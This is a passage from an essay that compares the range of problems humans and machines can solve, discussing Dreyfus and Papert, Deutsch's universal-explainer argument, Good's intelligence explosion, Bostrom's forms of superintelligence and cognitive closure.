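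The third argument concerns context. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and their meanings depend in turn on it. Dreyfus argued that a computer, because it needs definite data, would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle the meaning of any. Papert answered with an example from school algebra. In the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, each unknown depends on the other, yet the equations can be solved, giving x = 100 and y = 1. He also described a program by a colleague, Guzman, that picked out the separate objects in line drawings of solids. It combined evidence from the places where edges meet, each ambiguous on its own, until the whole picture made sense. Dreyfus had written that a machine could not see the outline of a transparent cube as a solid facing first one way and then the other. Papert said Guzman's program could do this with a trivial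 change.

Papert's more general complaint was that when Dreyfus could not think of a method, he concluded that there was none. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by reading through the list, although nobody uses a telephone directory that way. The failure of one algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, does not show that every other algorithm will fail. Showing that would require a mathematical proof, which Dreyfus did not attempt. Papert was more careful about what machines had achieved than his tone suggests. He called ambiguity a serious practical problem for programs that handle speech, pictures or text, and admitted that he could not point to a program that recognised family resemblances between faces as people do.

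### The four areas and the chess game

Dreyfus used the three human abilities he had described to sort intelligent activity into four areas. He thought researchers had succeeded in the two areas that do not need those abilities and had wrongly expected the same success in the other two.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter | Word-by-word translation, learning nonsense syllables | Good |
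| Non-formal | Meaning depends on a context that nobody has made explicit | Translating natural language, riddles, recognising varied and distorted patterns | None |
| Simple formal | Explicit rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Good |
| Complex formal | Explicit rules, but too many possibilities to go through | Chess, go, recognising complex patterns in noise | Slight |

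Dreyfus expected machines to go on surpassing people at manipulating symbols, and thought they could recognise some complex patterns that human perception leaves out. But like Descartes, he believed that some problems would remain that only people could solve, at least as long as the machines were digital. On his account, then, neither range contains the other.

The border between checkers and chess was the easiest part of the table to test. Dreyfus put checkers on the programmable side because a program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert thought any freshman could see that this was absurd. Even with only five legal moves per turn, twenty turns produce 5^20 lines of play, or about 95 trillion. A computer examining one every microsecond would need three years to choose a single move. Checkers has about seven legal moves per turn and chess about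 thirty. Programs for either game had to leave most lines unexamined, so the games differed in degree.

While Dreyfus's follow-up paper was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and the program beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game, adding only Dreyfus's statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the state of chess programs in 1965, not making a prediction. He was right about that sentence, but he had also written that the boundary of what computers could do "is near" and that further optimism bordered on self-delusion.

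Dreyfus's defeat is weak evidence about the best human players, but Papert used it to raise a better objection, that Dreyfus could not say where the boundary was. If Greenblatt's program, which played creditable tournament chess, did not count as a significant advance, then a "near" boundary might still lie beyond the ability of most people. If the program did count, Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place, and his method of finding it was unreliable. Either way, nobody could use the theory to identify which problems only humans would be able to solve.

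### What became of the non-formal area

Dreyfus's case rests mainly on the non-formal area, because it was the only one for which his table listed no kind of program. He called this area totally intractable, but digital computers now do the things he gave as examples. Translation systems can tell from the context which kind of pen held the toy box. Language models answer riddles, and image-recognition programs identify objects that are tilted, blurred or partly hidden. These systems make mistakes, as people do, and computers do not yet cover the whole area, in which Dreyfus included all everyday activities in indeterminate situations.

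The change came when programmers stopped trying to write the rules. In a survey of pattern recognition that Dreyfus quotes, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser wrote that no program could yet generate its own test features, the traits it used to tell patterns apart, so every program was limited by its programmers' ingenuity. A neural network generates such features in training. Researchers show it many labelled pictures, and after each error a procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. It can learn to recognise a chair without anyone having to define one. Dreyfus knew of an earlier program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that produced and evaluated its own features, but it recognised only five letters and he thought it as rigid as the rest.

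On one view, this history refuted Dreyfus. He had said that significant progress in the non-formal area must await "computers of an entirely different sort", but modern neural networks run on digital computers, which store every number as a definite string of ones and zeros. Papert had explained the mistake in 1968. The symbol x is definite even when the number it stands for is unknown, so a machine that works on definite symbols can still represent something indefinite. A language model does this on a large scale. It represents the word "pen" as a list of definite numbers that leaves the meaning open, and changes those numbers according to the surrounding words.

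On the other verdict, Dreyfus won, because he attacked the belief that intelligence consists in following explicit rules, and most of the field gave that belief up. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote in 1993 that time had proved some of Dreyfus's comments accurate and perceptive. Dreyfus said in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over." His 1965 report supports him on this point, because in it he quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asking for a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and whose individual components would have no simple, easily described function. This describes a neural network fairly well, except that Shannon and Dreyfus expected a new type of machine, and researchers built neural networks as programs for existing digital computers.

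Both verdicts can be true, because Dreyfus was right about the method and wrong about at least part of the range. His mistake matters more for predicting what machines will be able to solve. Machines have since managed the tasks he gave as examples of problems only humans could solve, though other everyday activities may still be beyond them. By 2007 he was arguing instead that a program would have to model the particular way people live in the world, with their bodies, needs, pleasures, pains and culture. Like Weizenbaum's demand for understanding, this requirement comes closer to describing who must solve the problem than what would count as a solution.

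### Landgrebe and Smith

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025), by Jobst Landgrebe, who has built commercial AI systems, and the philosopher Barry Smith, is the most ambitious recent defence of a permanent limit. They argue that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Building one would require a mathematical model that a computer can run and that reproduces what human intelligence does. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex system. By their definition, the parts of a complex system and their interactions keep changing, so its future behaviour does not follow the pattern of its past. They conclude that nobody can model such a system well enough for a computer to reproduce it.

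Conversation is one of their main examples. Each remark changes what the next one can mean, and the speakers may change their purposes halfway through, so no collection of past conversations is a representative sample of future ones. This argument improves on Dreyfus's because it applies to systems that learn from examples as well as to those that follow written rules. A trained network, too, is a mathematical model fitted to a sample.

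The weakest step is the claim that the machine must reproduce the human system. To compare ranges, we only need to know whether a machine can solve the problems, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov without any model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, whereas in conversation the problem includes a complex system, the other person. That is a better argument, but it has the fault that Papert found in the horse race. People have no exact model of one another either, yet they manage to talk by guessing and correcting their misunderstandings. Weather forecasters cannot model the atmosphere exactly, and tomorrow's forecast is still useful. To show that only humans can converse, Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain why approximations good enough for a person could not be good enough for a computer.

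The example has also become less convincing since the first edition. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and millions of people have since held long conversations with language models on subjects they chose. Defenders of the book can say that the models imitate conversation without taking part in it, but they would then need to explain what a person can get done in conversation that such an imitation never could.

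### Missing data and ill-posed problems

Two recent papers make narrower claims about problems that look solvable until someone asks what information they lack.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, consider missing data. Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of voters supports a candidate. Write p for the proportion of people who answer the poll, m for the candidate's support among those people, and u for the support among everyone else. The support in the whole population is then

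m × p + u × (1 − p).

The poll gives estimates of m and p but no information about u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Without further assumptions, the poll shows only that the true figure lies between m × p and m × p + (1 − p). Dominitz and Manski report that recent American election polls commonly have response rates below 2 per cent. If 2 per cent respond and half of them support the candidate, the true figure lies somewhere between 1 and 99 per cent. Polling ten times as many people at the same response rate leaves the interval just as wide. Medicine has a similar gap, because nobody can observe how a patient who received one treatment would have done on the other.

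When some people do not answer a poll, researchers usually get a single number by assuming that these people resemble those who did answer, which cannot be confirmed from the poll itself. Dominitz and Manski think intelligence lies in deciding which possibilities to take seriously. A solver must allow enough of them to avoid claiming knowledge he lacks, but not so many that he throws away credible information. They see no sign so far that the dominant machine-learning approach will do this better than people.

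That conclusion is weaker than the view that machines will fall short, because a machine that fails to beat people may still equal them. People have not solved this problem either, and according to Dominitz and Manski, researchers do not agree on which assumptions to make. If the missing answers cannot be recovered from the data, neither people nor machines can find the exact figure. Both can calculate the range of values consistent with the data, which takes one line of arithmetic. They must then judge which assumptions are credible, an ill-structured problem with no agreed test, so it is hard to say that anyone has solved it. Dominitz and Manski also limit their doubt to the present architecture, which leaves open what other machines could do.

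Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, come closer to Dreyfus. They hold that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising, whereas models learn mostly from the finished products of this activity, such as published papers and working code. The activity includes deciding which problem is worth investigating and how to frame it. It also includes recognising when a problem is poorly specified and refusing to settle on an answer too early. They say that current systems only appear to handle uncertainty in this way, and that none frames the problem it is solving. Dreyfus had made much the same complaint about the programmers who sorted the twelve rules of logic before their program started.

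Some of Richardson and colleagues' evidence comes from Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million choices people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But when testers removed the instructions, which a person would have noticed, or made them misleading, Centaur often still matched the choices people had made with the proper instructions. Richardson and colleagues are right that matching outputs can hide a failure to use the instructions. Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, however, so it is weaker evidence about systems trained to find correct answers.

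How much this matters for range depends on the problem. Richardson and colleagues distinguish systems that produce the same outputs as people from systems that go through the same process. When a problem has a clear test, the output is enough. A correct proof settles a conjecture however its author arrived at it. The process matters more when most of the difficulty is in framing the problem, as with the executive who must first decide what a sick-leave policy is for. Even for these problems, Richardson and colleagues describe a shortcoming of current designs, and they suggest rewarding systems for reframing problems as well as solving them.

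## The view that humans and machines share the same range

This view holds that the problems people could solve are the same ones that some possible machine could solve, so the failures of present machines do not count against it. Its defenders must answer the objection that people solve problems by a process machines lack. They usually start from the point that people and computers can both carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and enough room to write.

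### Turing's universal machine

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that breaks calculation into very small steps. It has a tape of squares, as long as the work requires, and a head that sits over one square at a time. The head can read the symbol in its square, replace it, and move one square left or right. A fixed table of rules determines each step based on the symbol and which of a few internal states the device is in.

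A short table is enough to add one to a binary number. The head starts on the last digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square left. If it reads a 0 or an empty square, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011, or eleven, it changes the last two digits to 0 and the one before them to 1. The tape then holds 1100, or twelve.

A device with that table can do nothing else. But Turing discovered that one fixed table can do the work of every other. A table of rules is only a list of symbols, so somebody can write it on the tape next to the number the other device would work on. The machine with the fixed table, called the universal machine, finds the rule that fits the other device's current state and symbol, makes the change, notes the new state and position, and starts again. It is slow, but it produces whatever the other device would have produced. Its parts stay the same from task to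 task and only the writing on the tape changes, contrary to what Descartes expected of machines.

Newell and Simon pointed out that Emil Post and Alonzo Church started from different ideas in logic and arrived at equivalent results. This agreement is one reason to think that Turing's definition covers everything people would call computation, though there are problems no computer can solve. Nielsen's *Interesting problems* adds that Church and Turing worked with pencil and paper, before modern computers existed.

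A person can also do the universal machine's job with only pencil and paper. Looking up a rule, erasing a symbol and writing another takes literacy and a great deal of patience. A person could even work out a language model's reply by hand, because the program only does arithmetic on its stored numbers and on numbers that stand for the text. So in principle, people can compute anything a computer can.

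### The physical symbol system hypothesis

For the two ranges to be equal, machines must also be able to solve whatever people can. Turing's result does not show this, because it leaves open whether human thought is a computation. Newell and Simon tried to fill this gap with a hypothesis about what intelligence requires.

Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They defined such a system as one that contains physical patterns called symbols and combines them into expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates a thing if having the expression lets the system affect that thing or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, "eggs" on a shopping list designates eggs because it changes what the shopper puts in the basket. Some expressions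 designate processes, which the system can carry out, as a cook follows a recipe.

They used "sufficient" to mean that a large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence, which they defined as "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action", within some limits of speed and complexity. They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, people included, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

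They made clear that this was an empirical generalisation, not a theorem. Their evidence was a growing list of programs, psychological research that modelled how people solve problems, and the lack of any equally specific rival theory. They wrote that any limits to the hypothesis "have not yet become apparent". But they also said researchers had begun with the easy and well-structured tasks, so Bar-Hillel's warning about extrapolating from easy problems applies to their list of programs too.

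Neural networks have since made it harder to defend the claim that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence. Most of the numbers in a language model do not stand for anything its developers can name, so either the model is not a symbol system or "symbol" covers almost any physical pattern. This matters little for the question of range, because a program that matches people need not be the kind Newell and Simon had in mind.

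The hypothesis has little bearing on whether machines could exceed people. It implies that a large enough system can match the human range, but Newell and Simon did not say what a larger or differently organised system might do. The view that the two ranges are exactly equal therefore needs a further argument that no machine can exceed the human range.

### Deutsch's argument

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, has supplied one. He sets it out in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, quotes at length, and in later essays and interviews. It has four premises:

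1. People can create explanations.
2. Whatever can be explained, a universal explainer can explain, and people are universal explainers.
3. All thinking is computation, so the hardware of other minds can differ from ours only in speed and memory.
4. People can add speed and memory with tools.

Deutsch concludes that no machine could grasp anything that people in principle cannot.

For Deutsch, creating an explanation means guessing at it and then criticising the guess, an account he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) gives the example of someone watching another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather kindling to put in it. To copy such complicated behaviour, the watcher has to guess what each action is for. Deutsch thinks that every thinking entity, biological or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally this way.

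The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies in the book that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If the obstacle is anything else, he regards the suggestion as a claim that the world cannot be explained, which he calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

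In an interview titled *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch more about hardware, including the possibility that love or mathematical insight depends on a special part of the brain. Deutsch answered that such a part would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could therefore replace it, and someone born without that part could have it added. He also guessed that an ape's brain could run the program of a human mind, although he called the experiment highly immoral. On his account, apes and people differ mostly in software.

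Deutsch also argues that machines can reach the human level. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he reasons that some program can simulate, to any level of detail, everything the laws of physics require objects to do. Since brains are physical objects, he concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that thinks as people do, must be possible. His argument is more direct than Newell and Simon's because it requires no theory of what intelligence is, but for the same reason it doesn't help anyone write the program.

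### Deutsch on language models

Deutsch does not think anybody is close to writing the program for an AGI. In Sana's 2025 podcast episode *David Deutsch*, he called a language model "nothing like" an AGI and said the technology was going in a great direction, but one that was "almost the opposite" of AGI. He finds the models very useful and thinks he writes perhaps twice as fast with them. In his view, brains, chess engines and language models are all universal hardware and differ only in their programs, and nobody yet understands the program for an AGI, even in principle. He would take a published theory of general intelligence, rather than an impressive machine, as a sign of progress.

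In a 2019 essay, Deutsch contrasts chess engines with an AGI. Programmers have improved chess engines by increasingly restricting the search to moves that lead towards a fixed goal. An AGI would have to be able to change the goal, for example by playing for the most interesting position instead of a win, or by inventing another game. Deutsch therefore holds that existing machines cannot do what people do, but that future machines could have the same range.

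In September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the physicist David Deutsch to consider a future model that worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum physics. The model would also be able to tell the story of how it did so and why it chose the problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, his reason was that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations.

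Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...* objects that one such success would not show mastery of a wide range of subjects. The objection is right if range has to be measured subject by subject. Deutsch doesn't measure it that way, because he expects the ability to explain to arrive in a single jump and then apply to everything.

Other writers think that general intelligence has already arrived. A commentary in *Nature* credits language models with it because of the breadth and depth of what they can do. Salvaggio (2026) replies in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that developers built these systems to produce the signs of intelligence that the commentary counts as evidence. Whoever is right, a program that produced a correct theory of quantum gravity without any story about it would still have solved the problem.

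### Is explaining universal?

Deutsch's critics often accuse him of confusing the ability to compute anything with the ability to understand anything. LessWrong user alanf, defending Deutsch, points out that he distinguishes the two. In the book, Deutsch says there may be levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer, and he calls it his "guess" that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer.

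This defence clears Deutsch of the confusion but leaves his second premise without support from Turing's proof. Turing could prove that one machine can imitate all others because he had defined exactly what a machine does at each step. Nobody has defined explanation so precisely, and Deutsch says that nobody knows how a program for it would work. Without such a definition, it is hard to be confident that explanation has no superior form.

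Patel asked Deutsch what could prove this view wrong. Deutsch said that no experiment could, since the theory is philosophical, but that anyone who calls a problem insoluble must explain why. Mathematicians can prove that some propositions are undecidable, whereas people who say that physics will never explain consciousness have no such proof. Deutsch's demand seems reasonable, but it also applies to his own conclusion that no machine could grasp what people cannot, since that too is a claim that something is impossible. He can explain why extra speed and memory would not put a machine permanently out of people's reach. But his only argument against new kinds of concept that people could never grasp is the conjecture that one kind of explainer can explain everything.

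The charge of supernaturalism is weaker still. If Rees's aliens understood something that people could not, the world would still be explicable, though not to people. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, but that does not make it supernatural. Deutsch can answer that people have crossed the threshold to being explainers and chimpanzees have not, but this assumes that there is only one threshold. The main rival premise, cognitive closure, is that the ways a mind forms concepts may prevent it from understanding some truths.

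### Executing a procedure and understanding it

The argument needs the premise about explanation because a person can carry out a procedure correctly without understanding the result. If people can imitate any machine on paper, they could imitate one that had ideas beyond theirs and still not understand those ideas. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant borrows the philosopher John Searle's example of a man who knows no Chinese but follows written instructions for answering messages in Chinese. His replies may be perfect, but he cannot tell what they are about. Another participant says that in kindergarten he could have learned the symbol manipulation behind some advanced physics, but would have had no idea why he was doing it.

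How damaging this is depends on the problem. If a problem has a written answer and a mechanical test, such as finding a proof that a computer program can check, executing a procedure is enough to solve it. A person with unlimited time could do so without an advanced machine, by writing out every possible text, shortest first, and testing each one until one passed. It is therefore easy to show, without any theory of explanation, that humans and machines have the same range for such problems. But this result is nearly useless for predicting what anyone will solve, because with an alphabet of thirty symbols the number of thousand-character texts has 1,478 digits.

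Other problems are solved only when the person who has them understands the answer. A physicist who wants to know why gravity behaves as it does has not solved her problem if she can't understand the correct symbols in front of her. For such problems, the claim that humans and machines share the same range depends on Deutsch's conjecture that people can explain anything that anyone else can.

### The cost hidden in "in principle"

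Even when solving a problem only requires executing a procedure, the number of steps can make it feasible only for a machine, though a person could also solve it in principle. At one step a second, a person would need about 3 trillion years to complete a calculation of 10^20 steps, more than two hundred times the present age of the universe. Eight billion people dividing the work equally would need about 400 years without sleep, provided nobody had to wait for anyone else's result. The fastest supercomputers perform about 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, so if each operation counts as a step, one of them would finish in under two minutes.

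*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a critique of Deutsch, compares his view to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, even though real ones have limited memory and speed. Deutsch acknowledged such limits when he told Patel that many travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. He regards these limits as separate from the question of what a mind can do at all.

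Patel asked Deutsch whether adults who cannot total a bank deposit slip could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, unless they have brain damage, because what they lack is knowledge and culture. He mentioned a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, though nothing about his brain prevents it. Patel found inherited differences between brains a simpler explanation of why some people struggle, and pointed to the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart. Deutsch replied that some unmeasured trait might lead families to treat such twins alike. Even if Deutsch is right, "could" in this sense includes much that people will never do.

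Speed does not help equally with every problem, however. Deutsch told Sana that a mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will do ten times as much thinking, but an astronomer who must wait three years for a satellite's data will wait three years whatever computer she owns. The gap between what humans and faster machines can feasibly solve should therefore be widest where calculation is the main obstacle and narrower where the solver has to wait for something to happen in the world.

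### Whose range a tool extends

Deutsch argues that humans could close the remaining gap by using the same hardware. He says an AGI that thinks very fast is just an AGI with a fast computer, and "a human can have a fast computer" too.

Whether using a computer extends the human range depends on what the computer does. When an astronomer has a computer calculate an orbit, she has posed the problem, knows the method and can check parts of the answer. She is using the computer much like a slide rule. But if an AGI on the same computer finds an explanation she cannot follow, the AGI has solved the problem, even though she owns the computer.

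A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests a case more favourable to Deutsch. If someone slowly added hardware to his brain, until his thoughts ran through it as easily as through the original tissue, he would come to regard it as part of his mind. He might then understand anything, though he could not necessarily explain it to his earlier self.

On that reading, people keep up with machines by becoming partly machine. The ranges then stay equal however far machines advance, but only because "human" now includes any machinery people add to themselves. This leaves open what people could understand without the additions. Deutsch probably would not object, since he already calls AGIs people and sees no difference in kind between them and humans.

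The defender alanf gives a reply that does not depend on surgery. He argues that people will be able to build AGIs only when they know how to write them, and that they will then be able to simulate them as well, so memory and speed will not limit human understanding. But developers already build neural networks by training them, without being able to explain most of what happens inside. If an AGI came about this way, its makers could run it, copy it and even work through its arithmetic by hand without understanding its ideas. Deutsch expects that nobody will build an AGI without first having a theory of how one works. Universality does not support that expectation, because a universal machine runs a program equally well whether or not anyone understands it.

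## The view that machines will solve problems no human can

The view that machines will solve some problems no human could solve, however long people worked on them, is a direct rival to Deutsch's conjecture that people can explain whatever any other mind can explain. The argument for it has two premises. The first is that some solvable problems lie outside the human range, which here means the problems people could solve. The second is that machines can solve some of those problems. The second premise is still disputed because it depends on how far machines can get beyond their designers and their training data. In *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, Aenugu (2026) calls it an open question whether language models can invent new abstractions instead of recombining old ones. The first premise has a longer history, and most of the arguments for it come from the philosophy of mind.

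### Turing and Good

Turing gave an early version of the view in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk on the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. He thought that if engineers could build thinking machines, the machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

He did not say whether the machines would solve problems beyond human reach or only solve the same problems sooner. Long life and good conversation would help them do either. He did say that intellectuals who might fear for their jobs would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. This suggests the second possibility, because the remark would offer them little consolation if nobody could succeed.

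In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965), a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better still. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind, and declined to guess what principles the later machines would use.

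The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the inference more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts with a machine that is more intelligent than any person and therefore better at designing machines, so it can design a more intelligent machine than people can. If people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers expects this sequence to lead to superintelligence, which he defines as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

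Even if every machine is more intelligent than the last, the sequence may not get far beyond human intelligence. Suppose intelligence has a single scale on which the cleverest human scores 100. The first machine scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before. The scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and never reach 120. Good's intelligence explosion requires gains that do not shrink like this. Chalmers recognises that the argument must assume this, and must also assume that one scale can compare such different systems.

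Even a large intelligence explosion might not add to the range of problems that machines can solve. Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, on activities that people already engage in. The comparison with a mouse involves a different kind of gap, because mice cannot do algebra at all, even slowly. To show that machines would solve problems no human could, Good would have to show that some problems are beyond people in the way algebra is beyond mice, and his inference from machine design does not show this.

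### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at tasks that they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, though it may be no better or faster at the tasks they can. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in an online reference work, defines this third form as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent".

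Of the types of superintelligence Bostrom describes, only quality superintelligence clearly involves solving problems that humans can't. He supports the idea by comparing people with other animals and with people who lack a particular mental ability. How useful his division is for comparing the human and machine ranges therefore depends on whether quality is really different from speed.

Speed and collective superintelligence are not very different in this respect. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a single fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, because it can do the parts of a shared task one after another. The guide answers the objection that a group contains people with different knowledge and approaches by arguing that one fast system could try different approaches at different times. But a group cannot always match a comparable fast mind. Someone who thinks and acts ten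 times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side may find it only a little sooner than one.

Quality is harder to separate from speed than it seems. People can carry out any program by hand, so someone who worked fast enough could write out whatever a quality superintelligence running on a computer would have written, and on this view its higher quality amounts to much greater speed.

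In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of it would add up to any human insight. The example shows that extra time is not enough for some kinds of mind. But a person, unlike a dog, can follow written instructions, even without understanding the result.

So quality differs from speed in principle only for problems that require the solver to understand the answer. Bostrom also thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so all of them can do the same tasks indirectly. By that measure, people who build a quality superintelligence share its reach, so indirect reach doesn't help decide whose range is larger.

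### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers hold that people lack the concepts needed to solve certain problems and would not acquire them with more time. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky divided questions into problems, which human minds are equipped in principle to solve, and mysteries, which they can never solve.

Chomsky's reasons came from his work on language. Children learn a grammar quickly from little evidence, which he explained by an inborn structure that limits the kinds of grammar they consider. The same structure would keep them from picking up a very different kind of language. He thought people also have an inborn capacity for forming scientific theories, which leads them easily to some theories and away from others. In his view, it is partly luck when a theory they can reach is true. He has often illustrated such limits with rats, which can learn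 many mazes but not one in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers.

Jerry Fodor argued for a similar limit, which he called epistemic boundedness, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A mind is bounded if its own structure restricts which beliefs it can come to hold. Fodor did not think boundedness depended on his famous theory that parts of the mind are separate modules. Whether concepts are inborn or come from the senses, people have only those concepts and whatever they can build from them, so there could be thoughts that nobody is equipped to think. This is a plausible argument that human thought has some limit, but it does not show that the solution to any particular problem is beyond that limit.

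The usual definition of cognitive closure comes from Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). On this definition, a type of mind is closed to a property or theory if and only if its "concept-forming procedures" cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, and armadillos cannot solve problems in elementary arithmetic. McGinn sees no guarantee that people can conceive of everything real either.

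McGinn's main example is the problem of how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, and then argues that people cannot form a concept of that property. They know from introspection what an experience is like, but not how it depends on the brain. They perceive the brain as an object with a shape, a colour and parts arranged in space, and he thinks no spatial property could explain how such an object could be conscious. People do form concepts of things they cannot perceive, such as molecules, by inferring what would explain their observations. But everything they observe in a brain is physical, so he expects them to infer only more physical properties.

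McGinn examines introspection and the study of the brain separately, but researchers can combine them. When a volunteer says that a light looked yellow while a scanner records her brain activity, her experience is one of the facts the researchers must explain. McGinn can reply that they still have no idea what would explain it. That is true, but as Papert objected to Dreyfus, failing to think of a method does not show that there is none. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals. Transcendental Naturalism and the Future of Philosophy*, also finds McGinn's arguments for closure inconclusive, and maintains that a mind made of modules need not be closed to such questions.

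Even if McGinn is right about people, his example may not help the case for machines. He distinguishes relative closure, in which some other kind of mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, in which no possible mind could. A machine could solve the problem only if the closure is relative. McGinn leaves open which kind applies to consciousness, but says he would not be surprised if it were absolute. He adds that a large increase in general intelligence would not help a mind that still formed its concepts of the world from perception and introspection. A mind that could solve the problem might have to think about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers. It is not obvious that a language model, which learns from what people have written about their perceptions and feelings, would be such a mind.

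The armadillo is better evidence of relative closure, because people can solve the problems it can't. Defenders of closure then have to show that people resemble armadillos in the relevant way.

### Whether people are like other animals

Daniel Dennett attacked the comparison with animals in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that a monkey is not puzzled by electrons because it cannot understand questions about them, whereas people have language and can at least pose the questions they supposedly cannot answer. Dennett also used Chomsky's account of language against Chomsky. If people can in principle understand every grammatical sentence of their language, they can understand every possible book made of such sentences, including the best short statement of the answer to such a question.

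McGinn had already described a mind that can ask questions it cannot answer. He took the idea from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that every simple idea copies something a person has perceived. A mind that really worked like this could see water freeze and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom. McGinn thinks the physical world would always perplex it. Children are often in the same position temporarily when they ask about things they are too young to understand, so being able to ask a question doesn't prove that one can answer it.

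Dennett is right, however, that the animals are a poor model for McGinn's example. They may be a better model for questions that people cannot pose. If such questions exist, nobody has tried to answer them, and they will not appear on any list of unsolved problems.

The argument from the possible book does not show that someone who can read a sentence can also understand it. Someone who opens a textbook of quantum theory in the middle can often tell that a sentence is grammatical without knowing what it means. The author can define the unfamiliar words, but a definition helps only if it leads back to concepts that the reader has or can acquire, and Dennett's opponents deny that it always will. The fact that a language has infinitely many sentences does not answer this objection, because an infinite set can still leave things out, as the set of even numbers leaves out the odd ones.

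Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry raise a more practical difficulty in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They separate the ability to represent a true theory from the ability to find it intuitive. Nobody can picture what quantum theory describes, but physicists can write the theory down and use it to make very accurate predictions. Vlerick and Boudry think that people who argue that some theories are closed to human minds are often considering only the unaided brain. Scientists work with instruments, notation and the help of other people, and these aids may let them represent theories that they couldn't represent on their own.

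People who doubt that human understanding has permanent limits can find some support in history. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond people because their ideas of matter come from the senses. McGinn cites this example and concedes that Locke now appears to have been wrong, though McGinn's own argument about consciousness also starts from the limits of perception.

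Aenugu collects cases in which mathematicians overcame an obstacle by changing how they represented a problem. Her explanation starts from the fact that people can keep only a few concepts in mind at once. Suppose the limit is four and a solver needs one idea out of 1,048,576. With an unsorted list, he may have to consider every item. But if he arranges the ideas in groups of four, the groups in larger groups of four, and so on, ten levels are enough, since 4^10 = 1,048,576. He then considers at most forty items, four at each level, provided he can tell which group to open each time.

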